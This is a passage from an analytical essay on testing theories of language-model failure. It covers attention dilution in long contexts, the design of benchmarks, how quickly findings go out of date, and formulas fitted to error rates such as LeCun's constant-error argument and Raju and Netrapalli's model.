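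The larger closed models of the time lost less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost nothing on VarSum and 1 to 7 points on the other tasks, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The exception was Claude, whose MMLU score fell from 82.2% to 14.6%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so poor reading cannot be the whole explanation. Refusals or answers in the wrong format are a more likely cause, and testers should count these separately.

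The Claude results also probably contain a misprint, because the rows for VarSum and HumanEval are identical. The VarSum row is probably the wrong one, since the shared baseline of 90.2% corresponds to solving 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems, and every other VarSum baseline is a whole percentage.

### Questions that share no words with the evidence

A model can find a fact in a text more easily when the question repeats the fact's wording. Modarressi and colleagues removed this overlap in NoLiMa (2025), short for "no literal matching". In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a long text contains the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

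If the dilution theory is right, such a sentence should have a smaller lead over the surrounding text, so the model should fail to find it at a shorter context length. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction. The table compares NoLiMa with RULER QA-1, a test with ordinary questions about one of many passages, and shows the effect of altering the position encoding. Self-Extend and STRING replace large distances between tokens, which are rare in training, with smaller, more common ones. QGPM, the paper's proposed method, adjusts the encoding according to the question.

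| Test and model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RULER QA-1, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| with Self-Extend | 36.2% | 31.7% | 27.1% | 22.8% |
| with STRING | 38.0% | 34.4% | 33.1% | 26.7% |
| with QGPM | 56.5% | 54.9% | 43.8% | 29.1% |
| NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |
| with STRING | 35.6% | 29.5% | 18.7% | 7.9% |

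As the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by about a ninth on RULER QA-1 and by more than half on NoLiMa. But the model answered only 36.7% of the NoLiMa questions correctly even at 4,000 tokens. Because it already struggled to make connections such as the one between the opera house and Dresden, its decline in longer contexts may have many causes.

The position results suggest that unfamiliar distance is one of those reasons. If so, using familiar distances should help only in long texts. STRING's results fit this pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, where it added 1.3 points at 4,000 tokens and 9.5 at 32,000, reducing the decline between those lengths from 19.5 points to 11.3. In Qwen3-4B, it helped at every length but did not reduce the decline. QGPM raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores most in the shorter texts, so its success provides little evidence about why scores fall as texts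 get longer.

Testers can learn more from a wrong answer if the model also cites its evidence. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses NoLiMa texts of 10,000 to a million characters and requires models to cite the sentence that supports their answer. A wrong answer with the right citation indicates trouble using the evidence, and a wrong citation indicates trouble finding it. The paper's title attributes failure to retrieval, while Du and colleagues attribute it to length. Both explanations can be right, because NoLiMa makes the evidence hard to find and Du and colleagues made it as easy to find as they could.

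*Context Rot*, by Hong, Troynikov and Huber, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that reliability fell as inputs grew, even on simple tasks. The database company Chroma published the report in July 2025. According to ZenML's summary, the decline also depended on how similar the question was to the hidden sentence, whether distractors were present, and how the surrounding text was organised. Dilution could explain the first two factors, since both affect the lead. Chroma has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells software that selects short passages for models to read, but a decline in 18 models from several developers is hard to attribute to one faulty product.

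### What else changes when a text gets longer

Some benchmarks make the task harder when they lengthen the input. Mai and Attia explain in *HELM Long Context* that the length setting in RULER's question-answering tests controls the number of distractor documents, so a longer input also makes the search harder. The same was true in the BlockSearch experiment, where the performance of the dense retriever and Gemini-3-flash declined together.

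Tests for newer models often ask for one item among several near copies. In OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), a long conversation contains the same request several times, such as "write a poem about tapirs", and the model has to reproduce, say, the second or fourth poem. If eight poems match the question equally well, each can get at most an eighth of an attention head's weight, however short the conversation is. The model has to use their order to tell them apart, and a theory of dilution does not predict how well it does that.

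The scoring also makes the result harder to interpret. Mai and Attia describe a program that scores each answer by its overlap with the correct text, provided that the answer begins with a required code. A model that returns the wrong poem about tapirs may still score above zero because the two poems share some text. A falling average could mean more wrong poems, more copying errors or more missing codes, and each would point to a different cause.

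GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the prompt with the links of a network and asks the model which points can be reached from a given start. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) lists it in its references as a multi-hop reasoning benchmark. A longer prompt contains a larger network, so every added line resembles the evidence, and following the links may take more work. High scores on MRCR and GraphWalks would be good evidence that a model can use long texts, but low scores would not show why it fails.

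Advertised context windows are even less informative, because they measure only how much text a model accepts, not how well it uses that text. For example, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of a million tokens for Anthropic's November 2026 model.

Long documents are rarer than short ones in training data, so a model gets less training in using distant evidence, even at distances its position encoding covers. The model's outputs alone can't show whether a failure comes from this lack of training or from unfamiliar positions. With an open model, researchers can give distant tokens familiar position numbers, as STRING does. If accuracy stays low, unfamiliar positions are unlikely to be the main problem.

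Software can also remove the evidence before the model reads it. In one experiment in *HeadMem* (2026), the program cuts the middle out of any input longer than the model's context window minus 512 tokens. If the answer was in that part, the model fails regardless of what its attention heads do, and the results resemble the U-shaped curve reported in 2023. A chatbot that summarises old messages can lose a detail in the same way.

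The model behind a product name can change too. Iacono (2026) notes in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggered its safeguards, Anthropic could route the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. If longer prompts trigger such a rule more often, a difference in results between short and long prompts could come partly from the change of model.

In long conversations and agent tasks, the added text includes the model's own mistakes. *The State of Context Engineering* (Breunig, 2026) describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro, while playing a 1996 Pokémon game, spent many hours looking for tea to give to a guard. The guard wants lemonade in that game and tea only in the 2004 remake. Breunig calls this "context poisoning", in which the model keeps returning to an error in its context. Someone who saw only a long session and a bad result could mistake this poisoning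 for dilution.

### A design that isolates dilution

To separate these causes, a researcher can keep the question and the evidence fixed and vary only the padding. The padding can be neutral, meaning ordinary prose about other subjects, or similar, meaning text in the same format as the evidence but about other people or things. For Liu's statement about the river's secret code, similar padding gives the codes of mountains and lakes, but never a second code for the river.

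*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Turowski, 2026) shows how much the kind of text can matter when its amount stays the same. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B each answered questions from four statements. Replacing one unrelated statement with an outdated version of the fact being asked about cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and to 87.8% for Qwen3. However, the outdated statement supplies a rival answer as well as competing for attention, so the experiment does not isolate dilution.

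Dilution makes an unusually exact prediction about the two kinds of padding. Suppose the prompt contains n_u neutral tokens and n_s similar ones, and the evidence leads them by Δ_u and Δ_s. The earlier formula for the weight on the evidence becomes

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta_u}\,(n_u+r\,n_s)},\qquad r=e^{\Delta_u-\Delta_s}$$

One similar token therefore competes as strongly as r neutral tokens. The sum in brackets is an effective length, measured in neutral tokens. Outsiders can't measure either lead, but they don't need to, because if accuracy depends on the weight, any two prompts with the same effective length should give the same accuracy.

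Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly with 16,000 tokens of neutral padding, 90% with 64,000 and 75% with 256,000. With 4,000 tokens of similar padding, it also scores 90%. Then 4,000 similar tokens lower accuracy as much as 64,000 neutral ones, so r is 16. The theory has no adjustable numbers left and predicts the result for every other mixture whose effective length lies within the measured range.

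The next table compares its predictions with those of two rival explanations. If unfamiliar positions cause the decline, only the total length matters. If the decline occurs because the model has more candidates to tell apart, only the amount of similar padding matters.

| Padding | Effective length | Dilution | Unfamiliar positions | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 similar | 256,000 | 75% | 95% | Below 90% |
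| 4,000 similar and 192,000 neutral | 256,000 | 75% | About 78% | 90% |

The prompt with only similar padding helps distinguish dilution from unfamiliar positions as the cause of failure, and the mixed prompt helps distinguish dilution from a harder task. Unfamiliar positions and a harder task could also act together, and an explanation combining them could fit almost any results if it had enough adjustable parameters. That explanation would be less credible than dilution if dilution had predicted the same numbers from a single constant.

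The researcher can also run every condition twice, once with the padding between the evidence and the question and once with the padding before both. Dilution should reduce accuracy by similar amounts in the two arrangements, while unfamiliar distances should reduce it only in the first. If the software cuts its input at a fixed length, accuracy drops suddenly at that length, for both kinds of padding, and only when the evidence is in the part removed. The researcher can detect such a cut by placing a few code words throughout the text and asking the model for them.

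Reasoning text complicates the test, because a model can quote the evidence before answering. The researcher should run the test with as little reasoning as the product allows, then again at its normal setting. The simple form of the theory applies to the answers given with little reasoning. If the decline disappears with reasoning, dilution may be real in the model and still not affect most users.

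A failed prediction would refute the one-constant theory, which is the version that makes predictions about closed models, but it would not rule out every form of dilution. The formula assumes that the leads stay the same as the text grows, whereas in BlockSearch the relevant document's score fell along with its weight. Such a drop would make accuracy depend on more than effective length. Anyone who proposed a more complicated theory would have to say what it predicts instead.

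### Questions hard enough to show a change

Many questions are too easy for current models to be useful in this test. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the independent developer NinjaHawk (2026) checked whether Claude Opus 5.5 got worse after its release. Of 2,336 questions from mathematics and science tests, the model got about 97% either right every time or wrong every time in four attempts. Such questions cannot reveal a small decline. NinjaHawk kept 78 questions that the model sometimes missed, added 12 as a control, and asked all of them every day with the same prompts and settings.

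NinjaHawk also set the threshold for declaring a change in advance. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. The standard error of each change was 1.8 points, so neither was close to statistically significant. Without a threshold, someone who expected the model to get worse could have cited the last figure as evidence.

A dilution test can use this method, but the researcher should choose the questions on one set of runs and measure accuracy, including accuracy at short lengths, on another. Some of the questions that a model misses in a few trial runs are missed by bad luck, and the model will do better on those next time.

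A tester needs about 430 questions for each combination of padding type and length to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 95% accuracy from 90% at the usual 5% significance level. At 256,000 tokens per question and the $8 per million input tokens that Artificial Analysis lists for Claude Fable 5.2, each combination costs about $900, not counting output. Distinguishing 95% from 75% takes only about 50 questions, which is a good reason to test where two theories' predictions differ most.

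Published tests are often smaller or less varied than they appear. *HELM Long Context* uses 100 examples for each task, so a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. *HeadMem* uses 290 NoLiMa samples at each length, but they come from 58 combinations of question and hidden sentence, each placed at five depths. If a model tends to pass or fail all five placements of a sentence together, the test provides much less information than 290 independent questions would. Parapar (2026) found in *Lost in the Evidence* that small sets of topics can hide or exaggerate the effects of document order, and recommends repeated sampling to find out how many topics give a stable result.

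The padding needs variety too. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, point out that a hidden sentence is easier to find when it is unrelated to the text around it. A fact about a secret code in the middle of a novel has a large lead because nothing else resembles it. A clause in a contract sits among similar clauses, so a model that finds the code in a million tokens may fail to find the clause in a much shorter document.

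### How long findings stay true

Even a well-designed test describes only the models tested. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released by eight developers between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they ran the same set-up on all the models and fitted a trend to the size of the effect by release date. They classed a finding as expired if the trend's value at the end of September 2026 was a fifth or less of the effect in the original paper.

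| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Missing facts in the middle of long inputs, inventing citations, miscounting letters |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Errors on two-hop questions, the reversal curse, jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models preferring their own answers when they act as judges |

(The reversal curse is the failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B".)

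Two of these verdicts bear on theories in the earlier sections. The tendency to miss facts in the middle of long inputs, which was among the best-known long-context failures, has largely disappeared. Models still make errors on two-hop questions, such as the one about the profession of John's mother, but fewer than before. Queen and Zou group these errors with the reversal curse as structural limits. Even so, the architecture alone does not determine the error rate, because newer models have lower rates and, as far as anyone outside the labs knows, most are still transformers.

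Results on well-known failures need some caution because developers may have targeted those failures, and the original test questions may have entered the training data. A model could then pass the old test but fail a new version of it. Papers that first report a failure also tend to overstate it, because striking results attract more attention. If the original paper exaggerated the effect, retests would find a smaller effect in old and new models alike, so exaggeration alone would not produce a decline by release date.

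Queen and Zou state that their verdict on an expired finding describes the trend, and that the effect may still be strong in some individual models. A company choosing a small open model should therefore run the test on that model.

Most evaluations of language models are published after the models' successors have been released. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models. Among those from 2026 whose newest model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. Faster peer review would solve only part of the problem, because the successor was already out when journals received 80.6% of the late articles.

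Iacono audited 40 studies from the year to July 2026 and found that the newest model in each was typically 281 days old when the study appeared. Only seven studies identified the exact version of a model, and only three clearly repeated their tests on a successor. Du and colleagues' paper leaves the version unclear, since its text refers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its results table to Claude 3.5. Turner's *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (2026) describes an April 2026 article which concluded that doctoral students outperform generative AI on certain exam questions, although the only AI it tested was GPT-4o, from 2024.

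The tests of the single-head tipping formula used GPT-2, Pythia and OPT, and the harm rates that Johnson and Huo took from *Fake Friend* describe ChatGPT-4o. These results are still evidence about those models, but to apply the formula to a chatbot of December 2026, someone would have to repeat the tests on it or show that the cause does not depend on anything that has changed since those models.

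### When a symptom disappears but its cause may remain

Defenders of a theory can reply that training has removed the symptom but not the cause. Iacono allows for this in a proposed classification of claims, in which scores and rankings go out of date quickly but a pattern of errors may persist after the score changes. Dilution is a good candidate to persist because it follows from the softmax itself.

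The formula shows how the symptom could disappear while the mechanism stays the same. With a lead of 9.7 over equal distractors, a relevant token holds half the weight at about 16,000 tokens. If better training raises the lead to 13.8, the token holds 98% of the weight at that length, and its share falls to half only at about a million tokens. A 2023 test with texts of at most about 16,000 tokens would then fail to detect the problem.

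This defence is acceptable only if it leads to a new prediction. In the example, the old failure should return in texts about 60 times as long, or in texts of the old length with more similar padding. The defender must specify the length or the padding before running the test. If accuracy doesn't drop at any length within the model's context window, the dilution formula may still describe the head, but it explains no failure that a user could encounter.

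Developers may also have removed the predicted errors by counteracting their cause, for example by sharpening attention in long inputs. That would support the theory. Developers can check this most easily, by switching the sharpening off and seeing whether the errors return, but anyone can do the same with open models. Without such a test, the disappearance of the errors supports neither side, because more training on long texts would have had the same effect on the scores.

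Outsiders can also compare which models fail. Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that a problem shared by every model in a study may be generic. A theory about softmax attention should apply to all models that use it, and less to those that replace most of it with linear layers. If the failure occurs mainly in small models or in one developer's models, size or training is the better explanation, and the theory has to account for the transformers that no longer fail.

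## Judging formulas fitted to error rates

Some theories predict a curve for how accuracy falls as a task gets longer. This is a harder test than a single yes-or-no prediction because the curve can be wrong at any length. But if researchers can adjust the curve's constants after seeing the results, a close fit may reveal little about why accuracy falls.

### The constant-error argument

The computer scientist Yann LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, presented the best-known curve of this kind. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

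$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

| Error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 2 × 10⁻⁴²% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |

LeCun concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to the trade news site PPC Land, he was still presenting the argument in September 2025.

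*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) accepts the algebra and identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

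The argument does not require errors at different tokens to be independent. Let e_t be the probability that the answer goes irretrievably wrong at token t, given that it has not done so earlier. The chance of a correct answer is then the product of (1 − e_t) over all tokens, which is true of any writer, human or machine. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if e_t does not fall towards zero too quickly. If e_t were 1%/t, for example, 91% of answers would still be correct after 10,000 tokens.

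Recovery matters just as much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of contaminating a clean run and a 5% chance of turning a contaminated run into a failure. Without recovery, 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 50% chance of repairing a contaminated run, 77% survive.

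Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of many five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning text, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. At a constant error rate of 1%, that would have taken 69 turns.

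The error rate rose during the runs, partly because earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues showed this by replacing the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still did worse after a faulty one. The constant-error formula was too optimistic for these models.

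Sinha and colleagues found that earlier wrong answers still made models less accurate when the models were prompted to write out their reasoning. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning (training on rewards) to reason before answering, which were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. When the whole task was given in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A constant error rate would have to be about 0.01% per addition to match GPT-5's result.

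Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply to LeCun that errors are uneven. They separate k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, from the rest, which are easy to predict from context:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens depend on distant context. If only those key tokens carried a 1% risk of error, 40% of 1,000-token answers would be correct, compared with 0.004% if every token carried that risk. But with a fixed share of key tokens, accuracy still decays exponentially with length, and only 0.01% of 10,000-token answers would be correct. Their reply therefore works only if the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the text. If a 10,000-token answer had only 100 key tokens, it would have a 37% chance of being correct. They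 offer this slower growth as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the error rates for key and other tokens on one benchmark.

### What long agent tasks can show

Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In January 2026 the evaluation group METR (2026) increased the number of tasks in its test suite that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens on such a task and succeeds half the time, the constant-error formula implies that e, the rate of fatal errors, is about seven per million tokens. This result doesn't contradict the formula, because some value of e fits any single success rate. But the evidence refutes the conclusion that these models are bound to fail on long tasks, at least at the lengths people now use. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the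 mistake, so many of its errors are not fatal.

Success rates at several lengths are more informative, though they can also mislead. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 runs by ten models. Average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, but was 52.1% on the longest. A single constant error rate cannot produce a curve that levels off this way, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can come close.

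Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per step and the other half carry 10%. Average success is 63% at 10 steps, 31% at 50 and 18% at 100. Someone who treated all the tasks as alike would infer a risk of 4.6% per step over the first 10 steps and only 1.0% between steps 50 and 100. The risk within each task never changes, but the inferred risk falls because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by step 50.

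Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this result. METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of the time people need. If the curve is no steeper than a certain limit, either a constant or a rising risk within each task could have produced it. Repeating each task helps to separate these cases. At 50 steps in the example, two runs of the same task both succeed 18% of the time, compared with 9% if all tasks were equally hard.

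### Raju and Netrapalli's formula

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, derived a different curve and tested it on production systems. Their theory covers repetitive tasks with one correct answer, such as adding long numbers. Every step needs only a few tokens from the context, and each token comes from a small set, such as the ten digits. The derivation makes four assumptions:

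1. On a given task, the chatbot behaves like a small transformer whose parameters differ slightly from those of an ideal one that never makes mistakes.
2. It outputs a wrong token when its final vector misses the ideal vector by more than a threshold τ.
3. The largest miss during an answer has q components, one for each direction in which an error is plausible. Across inputs of the same length, each component follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance v.
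4. The variance grows with the length c of the task as v = σ²c^{2α}, where σ sets the size of the error.

The fourth assumption comes from attention. At each step, the model gives some weight to irrelevant digits, as it would under attention dilution. The resulting errors partly cancel if they are unrelated, which makes α ½, but grow in proportion to the length if they all have the same direction, which makes α 1. Raju and Netrapalli argue that the errors can have the same direction because the same slightly wrong query and key matrices process every token.

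An answer is correct if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². Writing r for qσ²/τ² and setting α to 1, the probability of this is

$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\int_0^{\,q/(2rc^2)} t^{\,q/2-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which here makes the accuracy approach 1 for very short tasks. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to

$$a = 1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. The new formula therefore has a plateau of near-perfect accuracy, followed by a steeper fall. A smaller r makes the plateau longer, and a larger q makes the fall steeper. On very long tasks accuracy falls in proportion to 1/c^q. (The paper's main text gives twice this exponent, but its appendix has the correct expansion.)

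The fourth assumption cannot hold at every length. Attention outputs a weighted average, so its error can't exceed the distance between the vectors it averages. If one relevant token's attention score is 7 higher than the scores of the irrelevant tokens, which are all equal, the irrelevant tokens hold 8% of the weight when there are 100 of them, 48% when there are 1,000 and 90% when there are 10,000. The error grows almost in proportion to length at first, then levels off. The formula is most plausible while irrelevant tokens have a small share of the weight.

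### The test on three production models

Raju and Netrapalli sent about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all with reasoning on, usually with 200 trials at each length. In the nested linear task, the model repeatedly multiplies a number by an entry from one list and adds an entry from another. In the subsequence task, it finds the largest sum of non-adjacent items in a list. In their version of the Tower of Hanoi, it lists the first c moves for ten disks.

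The table lists the length 1/√r for each fitted value of r, with the fitted q in brackets. At that length, the formula gives an accuracy of 55 to 73%, depending on q.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| List reversal | 61 (4.2) | 66 (4.2) | 141 (1.8) |
| Nested linear | 102 (13.9) | 45 (2.8) | 132 (1.0) |
| Subsequence | 88 (11.1) | 51 (4.2) | 82 (13.6) |
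| Tower of Hanoi | 62 (3.2) | 34 (3.4) | 115 (3.0) |
| Addition | 16 (1.5) | 16 (2.3) | Formula fails |
| Addition by a set method | 24 (3.5) | 32 (3.1) | 21 (0.6) |
| Binary addition | 11 (9.5) | 15 (5.2) | 14 (8.1) |
| Multiplication by 7,869 | 7 (2.5) | 8 (5.5) | 11 (4.8) |

The formula fit the data well in almost every case, while the constant-error formula did not. This is a considerable success because the formula describes how accuracy changes over a wide range of lengths in three production chatbots, and the single-head tipping formula has never predicted a number for any production chatbot. The results also weaken the claim that models fail at long puzzles because their reasoning collapses, since accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi still fell with length even though the prompt explained how to work out every move.

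The formula overestimated Flash's accuracy when reversing short lists. On the nested linear task, the paper's measure of misfit was 0.09 for Flash, 0.2 for Pro and 0.7 for DeepSeek. Sampling noise alone should produce no more than about 0.25, so DeepSeek's curve probably has a somewhat different shape from the formula's.

On plain addition, the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy changed erratically with the length of the numbers. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that Pro switches between methods as the numbers get longer, which would violate their first assumption. To test this, they told Pro to split the numbers into digits, reverse them, pair them, add each pair and carry. Its results then followed a curve of the predicted form. This supports their explanation, though the fitted q of 0.6 implies less than one possible direction of error.

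The theory also suggested a way to reduce errors. If models confuse digits with one another, labelling each digit should help them attend to the right one. For multiplication, Raju and Netrapalli had Flash turn each number into a polynomial, so that the digit in the hundreds place became the coefficient of x². The fitted r fell from 0.022 to 0.0038, which raised the length 1/√r from 7 digits to 16. Flash with this prompt outperformed Pro with the ordinary prompt.

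However, besides changing the labels, the new prompt split the work into smaller steps, put each coefficient on its own line and included an instruction to check the conversions carefully. A fairer comparison would keep these other changes but give every digit the same uninformative label. If accuracy stayed high, the gain would not be due to sharper attention to labelled digits.

### How much credit a close fit deserves

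Eight tasks and three models give 24 curves. Each has its own r and q, so the formula uses 48 adjustable numbers. This is not excessive for 200,000 trials, but a curve that falls from 100% to zero is mostly described by where it falls and how steeply. Any reasonable formula with two adjustable numbers can match both.

Like Raju and Netrapalli's formula, an ordinary logistic curve in the logarithm of length has two constants. The table compares such a curve with the formula at r = 0.00025 and q = 4, which are close to the values fitted for list reversal by Flash and DeepSeek.

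| Length | Raju and Netrapalli | Logistic | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.9% | 97.8% | 74% |
| 40 | 96.0% | 92.5% | 67% |
| 50 | 82.9% | 82.0% | 61% |
| 70 | 48.6% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 19.1% | 16.7% | 37% |
| 150 | 5.0% | 3.1% | 23% |

The data can easily rule out the constant-error curve. But the logistic curve, which assumes nothing about attention, stays within four percentage points of the theory at all these lengths. With 200 trials per length, the standard error can be as large as 3.5 points, so only the combined results from many lengths could show which fits better. The two curves differ most at the end of the plateau, around a length of 40, so additional trials would be most useful there.

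Prediction is a stricter test than fitting. A researcher can fit both curves to the shorter tasks, write down what each predicts for the longer ones, and only then look at the results. The shorter tasks must include some failures, because accuracies near 100% are little help in estimating how steep the fall will be. The longer tasks should not be so long that both curves predict zero accuracy. Raju and Netrapalli made their data public, so anyone can run this test.

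Fixing some of the constants in advance makes the test even harder. Raju and Netrapalli interpret q as the number of plausible wrong tokens, which should depend mainly on the task. But on the nested linear task, the fitted q is 13.9 for Flash, 2.8 for DeepSeek and 1.0 for Pro, although all three choose from the same 19 numbers. Binary addition has far fewer possible wrong digits than decimal addition, yet its q is higher for both models whose decimal results the formula fits. These results suggest that q mostly measures how steep the fitted curve is.

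The data do not determine the value of α. On the nested linear task, α = ½ fits slightly better for Flash and DeepSeek, and α = 1 does for Pro. Raju and Netrapalli chose 1 because it makes the values of q easier to interpret. The curves therefore do not show whether attention errors add up in the same direction or partly cancel, although the derivation depends on this.

The choice of how to measure length can add further freedom to the fit. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) tests an exponential curve on mathematical puzzles, using the time people need to solve them as the length, and notes that many of the puzzles depend on one good idea instead of a long chain of steps. Raju and Netrapalli used list lengths, digits or moves, which are much closer to the number of operations than solving time is.

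To support the proposed cause, researchers need a prediction that competing explanations don't make. Any error that grows with length and causes failure past a threshold would produce the same formula, whether it starts in attention or in the MLPs. If irrelevant tokens cause the errors, adding more of them should reduce accuracy even when the required steps stay the same.

Zhao's experiments bear on this prediction, although Zhao designed them for another purpose. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B nested linear tasks of 24 and 48 steps and compared its accuracy on the first 24 steps, which were the same in both. In one experiment, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter task but only 573 of 800 runs of the longer one. In another, lengthening the lists in the prompt while still asking for 24 values lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, and then asking for all 48 values lowered it by only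 another 1.3. If the error rate per step were constant, accuracy on the first 24 steps would not have fallen in either case.

This is good evidence that unused list entries cause errors, as the attention theory requires. But with the recommended settings, the first six steps were as accurate in the longer task as in the shorter one. The difference was largest in steps 19 to 24, where the failure rate was 1.8% when the list ended there and 13.4% when it continued. A simpler explanation may be that models find the last entries of a list easily and lose their place in the middle.

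DeepSeek R1 has public weights, so researchers could test the mechanism directly. They could measure the attention given to irrelevant digits, check whether the resulting error grows in proportion to length, and reduce that attention to see whether accuracy recovers. A logistic curve doesn't predict any of these results.

### Whether failure is gradual or abrupt

A smooth accuracy curve can hide sudden failures because it averages over many answers. In May 2026, Dai and Fan examined individual answers to a counting task in *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They gave 126 model variants a row of identical letters, such as "a, a, a", and asked how many letters it contained, with tools switched off. At each stage, they drew 16 row lengths within 20% of a central value. A model moved on to longer rows if its average error was below 5% of that central value.

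The models typically counted correctly up to some limit and then gave answers that were far off. Past its limit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often answered 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when that was far from the true number. Changing the letter or the separator changed the limit in several models. Reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens without counting much further.

The 5% rule is a poor measure of abruptness. Around a length of 100, a model that is always off by one passes, but a model with a single answer off by 400 fails because that answer raises its average error to 25%. Plots of the individual answers are better evidence. They show the answers staying on the correct line and then suddenly leaving it.

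Sudden failure does not by itself contradict Raju and Netrapalli's theory. Their second assumption includes a threshold, and their curve is smooth because different inputs of the same length cross that threshold at different points. A row of identical letters has only one version at each length, so the theory would predict a sharp limit for it too.

The internal measurements are harder to reconcile with a gradual build-up of error. In Gemma 3 27B, an open model that first miscounted at 27 letters, Dai and Fan found a direction in the residual stream along which the position of the model's activations tracked the count. This position followed the count closely and lost its orderly pattern at the same point as the answers did. Accumulating error should have made it drift from the true count before the model failed. Dai and Fan also changed the model's answer by copying internal vectors from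 rows of other lengths into a run with ten letters, so these vectors do affect the count.

But restoring the expected position along that direction did not reliably correct failed counts in 40 trials, so the model must also use information that this direction does not capture. An error could have accumulated in that information without showing up in the measurement. Gemma also had to give its count immediately, while the models that Raju and Netrapalli tested could write out their working. A direct comparison would track the same internal quantities in an open reasoning model as it works through the nested linear task.

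## Comparing a theory with its rivals and with simple guesses

Researchers usually test a theory on tasks they chose with it in mind, and the theory usually does well. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, argued that language models fail when a task requires attention to carry too much information. They reported that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini solved tasks that are easy under the theory and failed even fairly small versions of the hard ones. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, derived a different limit from a logic whose only temporal operator refers to the past. The transformers they trained generalized perfectly to longer inputs for languages within that limit and consistently failed to do so for languages beyond it.

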